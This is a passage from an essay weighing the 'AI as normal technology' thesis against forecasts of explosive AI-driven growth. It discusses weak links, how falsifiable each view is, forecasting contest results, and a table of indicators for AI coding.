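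*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes much of the gap between the two groups to weak links. In Jones's fastest scenario, growth reaches 13% a year by 2040, a rate that would double the economy in under six years. On the optimists' side, Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) predicts at least 30%, which would double it in under three, because Bayesian Investor expects automation to happen earlier than Jones is willing to imagine. The two disagree about dates more than about the mechanism, and historical data can't be used to determine when AI will be able to do the last tasks.

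Weak links may also cause AI's harms to arrive before its benefits. Jones notes that damage to one link can be very harmful, for instance if someone used an AI that is superhuman at software engineering to hack the financial system.

### Does the thesis fit any outcome?

A reader of the newsletter AI as Normal Technology asked in a comment what would refute the thesis if slow and fast diffusion, and small and large harms, can all count as normal. The complaint has some merit. In their 2025 guide in the newsletter, Narayanan and Kapoor say that their framework seems "almost tautological" to many readers, and they describe it as a very weak claim. They also decline to give a scenario for 2035 or 2045, because they think people's choices could lead to radically different futures.

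As a framework, the thesis is close to unfalsifiable, because almost nobody denies that a technology has to be used before it affects the economy. The recommendation to keep people in control can't be false either, and following it would make the predictions harder to judge. If a law requires engineers to review all critical code, they will still be reviewing it in 2040, whether or not AI could do the job better.

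Narayanan and Kapoor predict that economic transformation will take decades and that the outer layers of software work will remain substantial, and events could prove them wrong on both. They have also predicted that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams of them, at forecasting geopolitical events or persuading people to act against their own interests.

Recent contest results already cast some doubt on the forecasting prediction. In September 2026, AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, an open forecasting contest that no AI had won before (AFP, *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*, October 2026). *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, December 2026) compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie, down from about 20 in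 spring 2025. A tie is consistent with the prediction, and these contests cover more than geopolitics. Clear, repeated wins by bots on geopolitical questions would refute it.

For AI coding, several measurements could separate the two views over the next few years.

| | Would favour "normal technology" | Would favour rapid change | Latest evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code and releases | Releases continue to lag far behind code | Releases catch up as models improve | 17.3 times the code, 1.3 times the releases |
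| Developers' time | More hours per product go into deciding and checking | Those hours fall, with no loss of quality | No good series since agents spread |
| Developers' jobs | Employment grows along with software output | Employment falls while output soars | Growing, but about 3 points a year more slowly than without AI |
| Reliability of agents | It improves much more slowly than accuracy | It catches up with accuracy | Up 5 to 10 points in about two years |
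| Pace of AI research | One-time speed-ups that level off | Each speed-up leads to a larger one | One estimate of a doubling, at one company |
| Other industries | Gains spread one industry at a time, over decades | TFP accelerates in most industries within a few years | TFP rose in 7 of 19 industries in 2025 |

Most of the latest evidence is closer to the second column, but much of it predates the models of late 2026. Some rows could also be tested sooner than others. Companies could measure developers' hours and agents' reliability within months, while national statistics would take years to show a change of even half a percentage point.

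The case for rapid change also needs to be testable. theahura calls it "almost tautological" that no jobs will be left for people if AI can do everything better, which makes that argument as hard to refute as the framework it opposes. Anyone who expects an explosion can also keep postponing the predicted date. Bayesian Investor's prediction of 30% growth by 2040 is more useful because it has a number and a deadline.
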